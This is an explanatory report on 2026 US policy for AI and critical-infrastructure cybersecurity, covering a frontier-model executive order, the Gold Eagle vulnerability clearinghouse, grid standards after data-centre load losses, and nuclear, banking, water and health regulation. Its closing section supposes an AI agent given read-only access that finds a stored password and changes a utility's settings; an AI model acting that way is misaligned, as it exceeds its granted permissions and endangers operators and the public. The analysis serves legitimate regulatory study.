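Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that the administration had already restricted new models, including through an export control ban on Anthropic that it later lifted. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary framework therefore has reason to expect pressure if it refuses. Many in the industry wanted more consistent rules, because companies can't plan for interventions if they don't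 know which models will prompt them.

The framework was due by 1 August. In mid-July the government had not published it.

### Who leads and who is only consulted

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work on frontier models. They must consult the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, among other bodies. Commerce's role was a late addition, since BGR found no mention of the department in the May draft's list. The NSA director must also consult certain officials before designating a model, but Commerce is not among them.

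The order demotes NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had been the industry's main government contact for testing. The order does not mention CAISI. The center can continue its own voluntary tests, but the NSA makes the designation that opens the new framework.

Involving the NSA makes sense because its staff know how real attacks work and can use classified information to judge whether a model has found something new. The reasons for putting the Treasury first are weaker. It is the lead agency for the financial sector, and large banks were among the earliest users of Mythos, but it has no special knowledge of pumps, turbines or hospital equipment. The Department of Energy, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services know those sectors better, but the order gives none of them a named role and refers only to "other agencies,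 as appropriate".

A related memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Department of Energy a more definite task. Trump signed it on 5 June to speed up the use of AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on protecting data centres and advanced AI. That work may make models harder to steal, but it gives grid operators no guidance on which models are safe to install.

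The benchmark also covers only cyber ability, and the order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If a new model were poor at breaking into networks but could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, the NSA director would have no basis for designating it, and the 30-day access would not apply. Biden's reporting duty had covered both dangers, but the order leaves the weapons risk to voluntary testing by CAISI and the companies' own safeguards.

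### Help for small operators

Section 2 of the order, on defence, gave CISA 30 days to issue binding operational directives, which are compulsory security instructions to civilian federal agencies. A town's waterworks does not have to follow them.

The order directs CISA to make it easier for states, local authorities and infrastructure operators to obtain security services and, where appropriate, covered frontier models. Its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, a group that includes waterworks. This focus fits the evidence about who faces the most immediate danger from AI-enabled attacks.

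Access to a powerful AI model solves only part of a utility's security problem. Suppose a utility uses one to examine its control system and finds 40 flaws. If 30 are in the software of a controller it bought, only the manufacturer can fix them. The other ten might be open connections and weak passwords, which the utility can fix itself if it has an engineer with time.

Funding is another difficulty, because Trump told departments to carry out the order with the money they had. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how CISA would pay for the extra services. It also found that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for the clearinghouse, the department's main new task. The order does direct the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding flaws, and the federal personnel office to hire more security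 specialists through the US Tech Force programme.

### How Gold Eagle is meant to move a flaw to a patch

The Treasury had until 2 July to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with companies that volunteered. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as part of the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA. The White House announcement, *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), adds that the clearinghouse uses only existing authorities and resources and had already begun receiving reports.

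The federal response addresses the volume of flaws, which AI now finds faster than people can repair them. In October, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in a single monthly release, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). September's total of nearly 1,000 was already about ten times the normal load. Microsoft credited AI-driven searches for the increase.

A repair also has to pass through several hands. In outline, the government's plan works like this:

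1. Companies and agencies agree who will scan which software, so that they don't waste effort finding the same flaws.
2. Someone reports a flaw. Gold Eagle's software checks that it is real and removes duplicates.
3. A report that meets the standards opens a case in VINCE, an online system for handling vulnerabilities. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs it.
4. Specialists at the institute's CERT Coordination Center contact the software's maker in confidence, giving it time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw.
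5. Government and industry engineers decide which flaws are most urgent and help to repair them.
6. Operators receive the patch, or advice on protecting equipment that they can't patch.

The last two steps come from the order and a White House official's comments to CNN. The government has explained the earlier steps in more detail. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes the screening process and notes that CISA wants Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts.

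Removing duplicates could prevent a backlog. Suppose 1,300 reports arrive each week and analysts can handle 1,000. The backlog grows by 300 a week, so after ten weeks it contains 3,000 reports and a new report waits three weeks. If the software identifies 40 per cent of the reports as duplicates, only 780 a week reach the analysts, which is within their capacity.

Operators could save even more work if they knew in advance which flaws attackers would use, because they could leave most of the others for later. Microsoft had fixed over 4,000 flaws in 2026 by October, but Hackaday cites an analysis that found only 26 Microsoft flaws added that year to CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

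However, nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will use. The catalogue records a flaw after an attack has come to light, and some attacks go unnoticed. The government may be able to guess better than a utility because it has intelligence about which industries foreign states and criminal gangs are targeting. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a legal briefing on Gold Eagle, reports that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization".

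### What experts doubted in August

A month after the launch, security specialists who spoke to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive were sceptical. Several of their objections in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) concern the plan's first steps.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and has long worked on how companies handle reported flaws, pointed out that the government can coordinate scanning only among those who join. Researchers who don't join will keep scanning what they like and reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. She thought a more realistic aim was to stop federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, believed the checking step was already less necessary because organisations had learned to tell real flaws from ones AI had invented.

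The work done by human analysts caused more concern. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center could not afford enough analysts, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months. In the example above, if the centre could handle only 600 of the 780 reports left each week after screening, the backlog would return and grow by 180 a week.

A collection of unrepaired flaws is also an attractive target, because an intruder who reached it could learn of weaknesses in many products at once without attacking each maker separately. The government's record gives some cause for worry. Luta Security refers to an incident in which access keys for CISA's cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months.

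Some critics saw no need for the project. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already doing the job well. He also argued that Congress had given CISA this coordinating role, and that the administration should restore the agency's staff and partnerships instead of building something new. CISA does have a statutory basis for the work, and its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* cites the agency's "broad authority" to receive information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The Treasury has fewer relationships with the researchers who find flaws, and Moussouris considered trust essential to persuading them to report.

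The Treasury had promised banks that the results of their security scans would stay private, including from regulators, but Gold Eagle is supposed to share findings across the government. In American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the greatest risk was disclosing sensitive weaknesses without knowing who would see the information or how they might use it. President Clinton's 1998 plan was meant to avoid this problem by keeping information centres separate from regulation.

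The experts were more hopeful about the end of the process. Lorenc thought telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was "a really important role for the government". Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software inside commercial products and may need help fixing flaws. Operators of unusual industrial equipment often have no patch available and need advice on other protections, such as disconnecting the device from the internet.

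Even a well-run clearinghouse can shorten only part of the time that a plant is exposed to a flaw. The security company Mandiant reported in March that patches appeared, on average, seven days after attackers could exploit the flaw. A waterworks that installs patches once a month, when it can stop its pumps, would install each one about 15 days after its release on average, for a total of 22 days of exposure. If Gold Eagle cut the first delay from seven days to two, the total would still be 17 days, mostly because of the plant's schedule, which the clearinghouse doesn't control.

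The government appears to have published no figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has handled, how many led to patches, or how quickly operators installed them, so the project's results are unknown. Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline at the start, because without one nobody could later tell whether the project had helped. Microsoft's record October release is not a reliable measure of the project's effect, because much of it came from the company's own searches.

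### What companies are doing themselves

Private companies began organising before Gold Eagle opened to reports. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected software suppliers and other defenders through a coalition called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI formed a similar coalition called Daybreak. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena try to coordinate repairs. Athena concentrates on open-source software, and its partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

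These groups have skilled staff, early access to the best models and direct contact with the people who write the code. Their members are mostly large technology companies and banks. A town's water utility benefits if the groups repair a program that its equipment uses, but the utility may depend on a specialised controller that none of them examines.

Overlapping schemes can also confuse someone who has found a flaw. Lorenc expected a "flowchart about who you tell in what order". Anthropic has said it will take part in Gold Eagle. The White House has not named the other participants, so outsiders can't tell how much of the industry the clearinghouse covers or whether any small operators have joined.

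### The law that protects threat sharing

Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA despite the shared initials. The law shields companies from some legal risks when they share information about digital threats with each other and with the government. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* explains that it also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break wiretapping rules.

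Suppose a power company finds an intruder's program on its network. Its engineers want to send a copy, along with records of the intruder's traffic, to 20 other utilities. Without the law's protection, the company's lawyers might worry that the records contained customers' private messages, or that admitting a weakness would lead to a lawsuit. They could reasonably ask for a few days to check, but an AI-driven intrusion can be over in hours.

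Congress has kept the law in force through short extensions. In July, The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* reported that the law's main protections would end on 30 September 2026. By 13 November, the expiry had moved to December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). There appears to be no public report of a further renewal as of 5 December.

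An expiry would remove a protection the voluntary arrangement depends on, at a time when the administration wants companies to disclose more. It would not close the clearinghouse or make all sharing illegal. Repeated short extensions also do some harm, because a company that signs a three-year data-sharing agreement can't be sure its legal position will last three months.

### CISA's programmes and the warnings of late 2026

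CISA has a part in almost every task in the June order, although it lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025. It also began to rebuild the contacts with industry that the administration cut, and its ANCHOR-CI framework replaces the partnership council that DHS abolished. CISA's 2030 strategy focuses on the most damaging failures, which is a sensible use of a smaller workforce, but a small town's waterworks is unlikely to be a high priority.

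Two of the latest federal efforts, the FBI's Countershift campaign and an appeal about encryption, consist of advice. On 2 December, US officials urged a quicker move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after unpublished discoveries about the cryptography now in use. The Record reported that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Utilities rely on encryption to protect remote connections to their equipment, and old controllers may be unable to run the new methods. Replacing those controllers could take years, so owners have reason to start by listing which encryption each device uses.

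### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reproduces the text. The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, so agencies must use it in new reports even for a simple program that forecasts a town's demand for water. They do not have to rewrite earlier rules or contracts.

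Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private companies. The order could still affect later laws. The president's science and technology adviser had until 28 November to propose a legal definition of super intelligence. If Congress adopted a narrower definition than the present one, laws on AI might no longer cover simple programs in control rooms. The order does not require the White House to publish the proposal.

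Five days after signing the order, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management and Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Pentagon. STL.News (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff and has no broad enforcement or regulatory powers of its own.

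None of the four comes from the Treasury, Energy, DHS or another civilian department that leads an infrastructure sector. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) highlighted CISA's absence. The group has promised to consult infrastructure operators, but CISA already had the job of combining information from all 16 sectors.

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for it to recommend what the government should do about AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The request returned biosecurity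 to the agenda after the June order had left it out, though only as a subject for study.

Michael is designing a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (users getting around a model's safeguards). The task force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but no new rule backed this threat. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* cites a White House account that the task force discussed no new laws or regulations at its first meeting. In November Michael described progress on national standards for developers' reports, and the task force considered how to encourage infrastructure operators to disclose attacks as well.

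Officials would need reports from both AI developers and utilities, and a way to match them, to work out how often AI-enabled attacks reach physical equipment. A developer may notice that someone is using its model to scan hundreds of water utilities but can't see what happened inside them, while a utility can see that an intruder changed the limits in a controller but may not know whether AI was involved. The Force has not announced any plan to match the reports, and CISA would be a natural place to do it.

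Existing criminal law gives the government firmer powers. The June order had already directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. On 13 October Attorney General Todd Blanche set up a separate Super Intelligence Task Force inside the Justice Department. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases and be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. Prosecution may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it offers much less protection against foreign intelligence services and none to a utility that an attack has already shut down.

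### The tasks and their legal force

The dates below for Executive Order 14409 come from the Congressional Research Service's list. A deadline in the table does not mean the agency met it.

| Task | Lead body | Legal force | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a classified cyber benchmark and a threshold for covered frontier models | Treasury, NSA and CISA; the NSA director designates models | Binds the agencies; developers choose whether to take part | 1 August 2026 |
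| Design the framework for access of up to 30 days and for trusted partners | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Voluntary for developers | 1 August 2026 |
| Form the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | Treasury | Voluntary for companies | 2 July 2026; announced 14 July |
| Issue security directives for civilian federal systems | CISA | Binding on civilian federal agencies only | 2 July 2026 |
| Help states and infrastructure operators obtain security tools | CISA | An offer, which operators may decline | 2 July 2026 |
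| Look for grants to support AI tools that find flaws | Office of Management and Budget | Instruction to the agency | 2 July 2026 |
| Expand the hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | Instruction to the agency | 1 August 2026 |
| Give priority to prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime | Department of Justice | Existing criminal law, which binds everyone it covers | None |
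| Propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" | President's science and technology adviser | None unless Congress passes it | 28 November 2026 |
| Recommend the government's role in AI | Super Intelligence Force | Advice to the president | 12 February 2027 |
| Design a system for AI developers to report incidents | Emil Michael, for the Super Intelligence Force | No new rule announced | None announced |
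| Renew the 2015 law on sharing threat information | Congress | Statute that gives legal protection to those who share | Before it expires in December 2026 |

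## What sector regulators can require by the end of 2026

Sector regulators can impose binding rules on operators, but under laws that Congress wrote mostly for other dangers. Few of their rules mention AI, but the rules apply when AI affects something the agency already regulates, such as a circuit breaker, a reactor or a bank's payments. Regulators' powers differ so much that the same program can face regular inspection in one sector and none in another.

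### How a grid standard becomes binding

Electricity has one of the most developed systems. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later Congress made reliability standards compulsory. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) sets out the law behind them, section 215 of the Federal Power Act. FERC certifies one organisation to write the standards and has chosen the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC).

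A standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A NERC committee authorises a project, and engineers from the industry write a draft.
2. Companies and other interested parties comment and vote on it.
3. NERC's board adopts the standard.
4. FERC approves it or sends it back.
5. NERC and its regional partners audit companies and penalise violations, under FERC's oversight. FERC can also enforce the standard itself.

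FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular problem by a set date, but it can't write the standard itself. The maximum penalty is more than $1.5 million a day for each violation.

The people who write the standards know the equipment, but the companies that must obey the standards also vote on them, and the process can take years. The standards mainly cover the high-voltage grid, while states regulate the local lines that bring power to homes. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) found that by August no state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations. Only Arizona's had opened an inquiry, asking utilities how they used AI for forecasting, buying power and planning.

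### Where grid standards reach AI tools

NERC appears to have no binding standard specifically for AI in control rooms. Its critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards cover computers according to how they could affect the grid. The strictest requirements apply to devices whose failure or misuse could harm the high-voltage grid within 15 minutes.

An AI agent that can open circuit breakers would meet this test. A program that forecasts next week's demand probably would not, because staff would have days to notice a mistake. But it could still fall under some of the standards if it were connected to the control computers. According to Mondaq, systems with such access must meet requirements on who can use them, how the company manages changes and how it checks for weaknesses.

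FERC's auditors have begun to apply these standards to AI. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* reports that commission staff raised AI tools' access as an issue under CIP-004, the standard that governs who may access protected systems and information. For example, an engineer approved to view a substation's layout might use an AI assistant that sends the layout to a supplier's computers. The company may never have considered who at the supplier can see it.

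Existing security checks might also miss an update to an AI model. Under CIP-010, a company records a baseline for each protected computer, including its software versions and open network ports, and checks changes against it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* points out that a supplier can update a model without changing that baseline. For example, if the supplier replaces the model in its own data centre, an assistant that only summarised alarms in June might recommend switching actions in July. The program on the utility's computer would be the same, so the utility's usual check might not start.

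Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* therefore asks which updates should make a utility reconsider access rights or a system's category. Ampyx Cyber sells consulting on such questions, but the gap follows from how the standard works. A utility could close much of the gap by contract, if its supplier agreed to announce every change of model and let the utility test it first.

A company can't avoid a penalty just because software made the decision. According to Mondaq, NERC penalises unintentional as well as intentional violations, and considers whether the company reported the problem itself, cooperated and had a compliance programme. A utility that kept good records of how it tested an agent would probably fare better than one that installed it without testing it.

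FERC has given more explicit advice on AI in energy trading, where software decides when to buy and sell power. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) describes recommendations that FERC's enforcement office published on 19 November. The office recommends that companies test AI strategies on past market data, audit them regularly, and keep the prompts and instructions they used to train the models. These records matter because FERC has to prove intent in manipulation cases, and it may look for evidence in how people trained and supervised the software. Relying on AI is no defence against a charge of manipulation. Companies are legally bound by the ban on manipulation, but not by the advice itself.

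The industry is trying to fill the remaining gap on operational safety. In August the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit research body, started SAFERai.power with more than 25 members, including utilities, technology companies and regulators. EPRI (2026) promises a common list of ways AI can fail, levels of autonomy, and a free tool for judging whether a system is ready to use. Utilities don't have to use the work now, but NERC could later draw on it for a standard.

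### Data centres that left the grid together

The clearest example of regulators moving from advice to binding AI-related rules concerns the data centres that house AI. Large data centres can endanger the grid by disconnecting from it at the same moment, whatever their computers are doing. When this has happened, the data centres' power equipment caused it, not an AI model.

NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first large event, which happened in Virginia at about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024. A device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. As designed, the line's safety equipment cut the power, then tried several times to restore it in case the fault had cleared. This produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 per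 cent of normal.

About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid, although the utility had not disconnected anyone. Data centres have batteries that take over when the voltage drops, and many return to the grid as soon as it recovers. But some are set to switch to backup power after repeated drops, typically three within a minute, and to stay on it until someone reconnects them by hand. In this incident, the third drop came about 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

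Each piece of equipment had worked as its owner intended. The line's controls tried to restore service, and the data centres protected their computers. NERC attributed most of the loss to the interaction between the two.

Losing demand can be as dangerous as losing a power station. Generators produce more electricity than people are using, so they speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency reached only 60.047 hertz, and operators brought the voltage down by switching off equipment that supports it. NERC warned that the risk would increase as the data centres grew.

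On 22 July 2026, PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand when data centres left the grid, the largest event of this kind in its history. A 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m., and a first group of data centres, using 2,970 megawatts, switched to backup power. That pushed the voltage up, and a second group using 1,099 megawatts left in response. PJM's total demand fell 3.8 per cent, from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. Its operators restored the balance in nine minutes, within the 30 that NERC's standards allow, and the grid suffered no significant harm.

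The second wave is more worrying because one group of data centres, by disconnecting to protect itself, caused another to disconnect. If more data centres share the same settings, each wave could be larger. PJM considers the settings too sensitive, since data centres should be able to stay connected through a fault that the grid clears normally, an ability called "ride-through".

In 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert that recommended ways for grid companies to study and connect large users. Their replies showed that most lacked adequate procedures. On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting data on how each site reacts to voltage drops, installing recorders, and setting up direct communication between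 control rooms and data centres. Planners should also ask what a site is for, and study it again if its owner converts it from cryptocurrency mining to AI training.

Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report their progress by 3 August, but NERC could not penalise them for failing to take the seven actions. Data-centre owners did not receive the alert because NERC's standards did not yet apply to data centres.

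On 16 July, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by the end of the year, because it wanted more certainty than "voluntary timelines" could give. In August NERC (2026) published three drafts for comment, on connecting and modelling data centres, exchanging operating data with them, and coordinating their protective equipment with the grid's. The industry approved the drafts in October, and NERC filed its proposals with FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC appears not to have approved them yet.

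The proposals became narrower. In May NERC was considering registering sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts. By August a NERC (2026) presentation to the Texas grid operator gave thresholds of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports the same thresholds in the version that passed the vote. Ten 40-megawatt sites in one county could therefore together remove 400 megawatts without any of them having to register.

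The larger omission is ride-through, or how much grid disturbance data centres must tolerate without disconnecting. The first standards will help planners predict when data centres will disconnect, but PJM does not expect ride-through rules until 2027. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) reports that PJM already asked FERC in November to approve its own ride-through requirements for large computing sites. If FERC agrees, data centres in PJM's area will have to meet those requirements as a condition of using the grid.

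NERC published its review of the first event in January 2025 and filed binding standards nearly two years later. It took that long even though the danger was well documented and measurable in megawatts, and nobody seriously disputed the regulator's powers.

### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stronger powers over individual plants than FERC has over grid companies. No one may run a reactor without an NRC licence, NRC inspectors work permanently at each operating plant, and the agency can order a reactor to shut down. It has no separate licence for AI, so an owner who wants to install AI must check whether the plant's existing licence allows the change.

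Under section 50.59, the NRC's long-standing rule on plant changes, the owner first assesses how a change would affect safety. If the effect is small enough, the owner can make the change without the NRC's approval. The owner must apply to amend the licence if the change would more than minimally increase the chance that important safety equipment malfunctions, or could create a new type of accident. NRC staff then review the evidence, and members of the public affected by the change can request a hearing.

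The first uses have been on the safe side of this line. In late 2024 the Diablo Canyon plant in California began installing a generative AI system that helps staff search technical documents. A wrong search result could mislead an engineer, but the system cannot move a control rod. NRC rules allow only licensed operators to handle the reactor's controls, and software can't hold an operator's licence, so an owner who wanted an AI to adjust the reactor's power would probably need an exemption or a new rule as well as a licence amendment.

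The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI ranks systems by autonomy, from those that give staff information to those that act on their own. More autonomous systems would generally need closer review. In 2024 the commission published principles for nuclear AI with the British and Canadian regulators, and a study it had ordered identified gaps in its guidance. Companies can learn from these documents what questions to expect, but the documents don't set a standard that systems must meet.

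Such a mark would be hard to set because reviewers usually want to know how safety software will respond to every relevant input. Engineers can list the responses of a simple program that shuts down a pump at a certain temperature, but not those of a large neural network. Fixed limits in a separate, already approved system could help, but the NRC would have to be sure that the AI could not interfere with that system.

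A separate 2009 rule requires nuclear plants to protect digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness against cyberattack, and it would cover AI in any of them. Some of the procedure may change, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due in November 2026. Only Congress can change the licence requirement itself, which comes from the Atomic Energy Act.

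### Banks and their models

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance on model risk. They defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. Banks were to test each model, have people independent of its developers challenge it, and keep a list of the models they used.

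A program that gives each card payment a fraud score from 0 to 100 fits this definition easily. A chatbot that drafts letters does not, even though its mathematics is far more complicated, because its output is text. An agent that reads a customer's complaint and decides to refund a payment falls between the two.

In April 2026 the supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that covers conventional machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. The most detailed advice on checking models therefore does not cover these systems, which banks find the hardest to check.

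Bank supervisors can still act on generative AI. Guidance on models was never itself binding, and the agencies confirmed in 2021 that they do not take enforcement action for violations of guidance. Their power comes from statutes that forbid unsafe or unsound banking practices. If an AI agent sent customers' money to the wrong accounts, examiners could object whether or not the agent counted as a model. The agencies can demand records and require changes. In serious cases they can issue a cease-and-desist order, which a court can enforce, and impose fines that exceed $2 million a day at the top level.

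The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 also lets bank examiners inspect certain services that outside companies perform for banks, which could include running an AI system. Few other infrastructure regulators can inspect suppliers this way.

It is less certain how firmly supervisors will use these powers. In October 2025 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed to concentrate on practices that could cause material financial harm, and to issue fewer criticisms of weak procedures. Under that approach, examiners might find it harder to object to a poorly tested AI agent before it caused a financial loss.

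### The attempt to inspect water utilities' computers

The EPA tried to use an old law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, to require security checks at water systems. States that enforce the act inspect most community water systems every three years in what the law calls a sanitary survey. An inspector looks at the source, the treatment plant, the pumps, the storage tanks and how staff run them. If the inspector finds a significant deficiency, such as a hole in a tank's roof, the state must make the utility fix it.

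On 3 March 2023 the EPA told states in a memorandum that these surveys had to cover the cybersecurity of operational technology. The EPA reasoned that the regulations already required inspectors to review a utility's "equipment" and "operation", and that a computer controlling a pump was part of both. An insecure controller could therefore be a significant deficiency. The same reasoning might have applied to an AI agent that ran the pump, at least if the agent created a security weakness.

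Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa challenged the memorandum in the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit that April, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had created a new duty without the public notice and comment required for a new rule, and had gone beyond what the statute allowed. They also objected that sanitary inspectors were not trained to judge computer security, and that small towns would struggle to pay for repairs.

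The court suspended the memorandum in July 2023 while it considered the case. The EPA withdrew it in October, so the judges never decided whether the Safe Drinking Water Act covers computer systems. The EPA could try again with a formal rule, but the rule would be harder to defend now because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

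A 2018 law requires water utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess the risks to their systems, including their computers, write an emergency plan, and certify to the EPA every five years that they have done both. About four in five community water systems are too small for the law to cover. In May 2024 the EPA reported that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating the law's requirements. The agency can fine a utility that has no assessment, but the law does not require utilities to fix every weakness they find.

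The EPA can also issue an emergency order if contamination, or a threatened deliberate attack, puts people's health in imminent and substantial danger and the state has not acted. It could use this power if an AI agent began overdosing chlorine, but probably could not use it just because a utility had connected an untested agent to its pumps, before anything had gone wrong.

A bill first introduced in Congress in 2024 would create an organization for the water sector, modelled on NERC, to write cybersecurity standards for the EPA to approve. The bill has not become law.

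### Hospitals, aircraft and pipelines

In health care, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the makers of medical devices, including AI that reads scans or warns of sepsis. Many of these products need its permission before they go on sale, and it can seek to have dangerous ones removed. Since the end of 2022, a maker has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The maker can then update the AI within the plan's limits. Such plans are one answer to the silent updates that grid companies face. However, the FDA doesn't supervise how hospitals use the devices each day.

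Much of the AI in hospitals is inside record-keeping software, which the Department of Health and Human Services certifies separately. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the department is loosening its certification requirements from 28 December. Developers of certified software will no longer have to give users standard facts about how a predictive tool was made or follow set practices for managing its risks. The department kept the security and privacy criteria. New federal rules on the security of patient data should follow in 2027, according to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates* (2026).

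Aviation is regulated more like nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design, including its software, before airlines can fly it, and can ground a whole fleet. The FAA's 2024 plan for AI distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. The first are easier to approve because the aircraft carries the same program that engineers tested. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so it is both the operator and the safety authority there.

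The Transportation Security Administration has kept renewing the pipeline security directives it introduced in 2021. The directives require owners to separate their control computers from their office networks, restrict access, watch for intruders and fix known flaws. These duties apply whether or not the software is AI. In November 2024 the agency proposed a permanent rule to replace the directives.

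### The incident-reporting rule and AI failures

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) should give every sector a common reporting duty, but it is not yet in force. CISA missed its September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits* (2026) reported that it was still under review on 11 November. The rule appears not to have been published as of 5 December, and National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

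Industry objections to the April 2024 draft account for part of the delay. Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) lists complaints that the draft covered too many companies, duplicated other reporting duties and would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents. CISA held more public meetings in March and April 2026 and asked whether to change or drop the size limits, so the final text may differ from the draft.

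Whether the rule covers AI depends mainly on the definition of an incident. National Law Review quotes the definition as an event that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority," an information system or the information on it. The incident must also cause substantial harm, such as a serious effect on safety or a major disruption of operations.

An attack using AI would count if it did enough harm, because the definition does not depend on the attacker's tools. An attack on the operator's own AI would also count at that level of harm. For example, if an intruder corrupted the readings that a pump-scheduling program relied on and the town lost its water, a utility large enough to be covered by the rule would have to report the attack.

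An AI that fails by itself probably would not count. If the same program emptied the tank because its training data included no heatwaves, nobody would have acted without lawful authority. An agent that went beyond its permissions is harder to classify. If a utility let an agent only read its settings, and the agent found a stored password and used it to change them, lawyers could argue that the agent had no authority, or that the utility was responsible for everything its own software did. CISA could settle this in the final rule or in later guidance.

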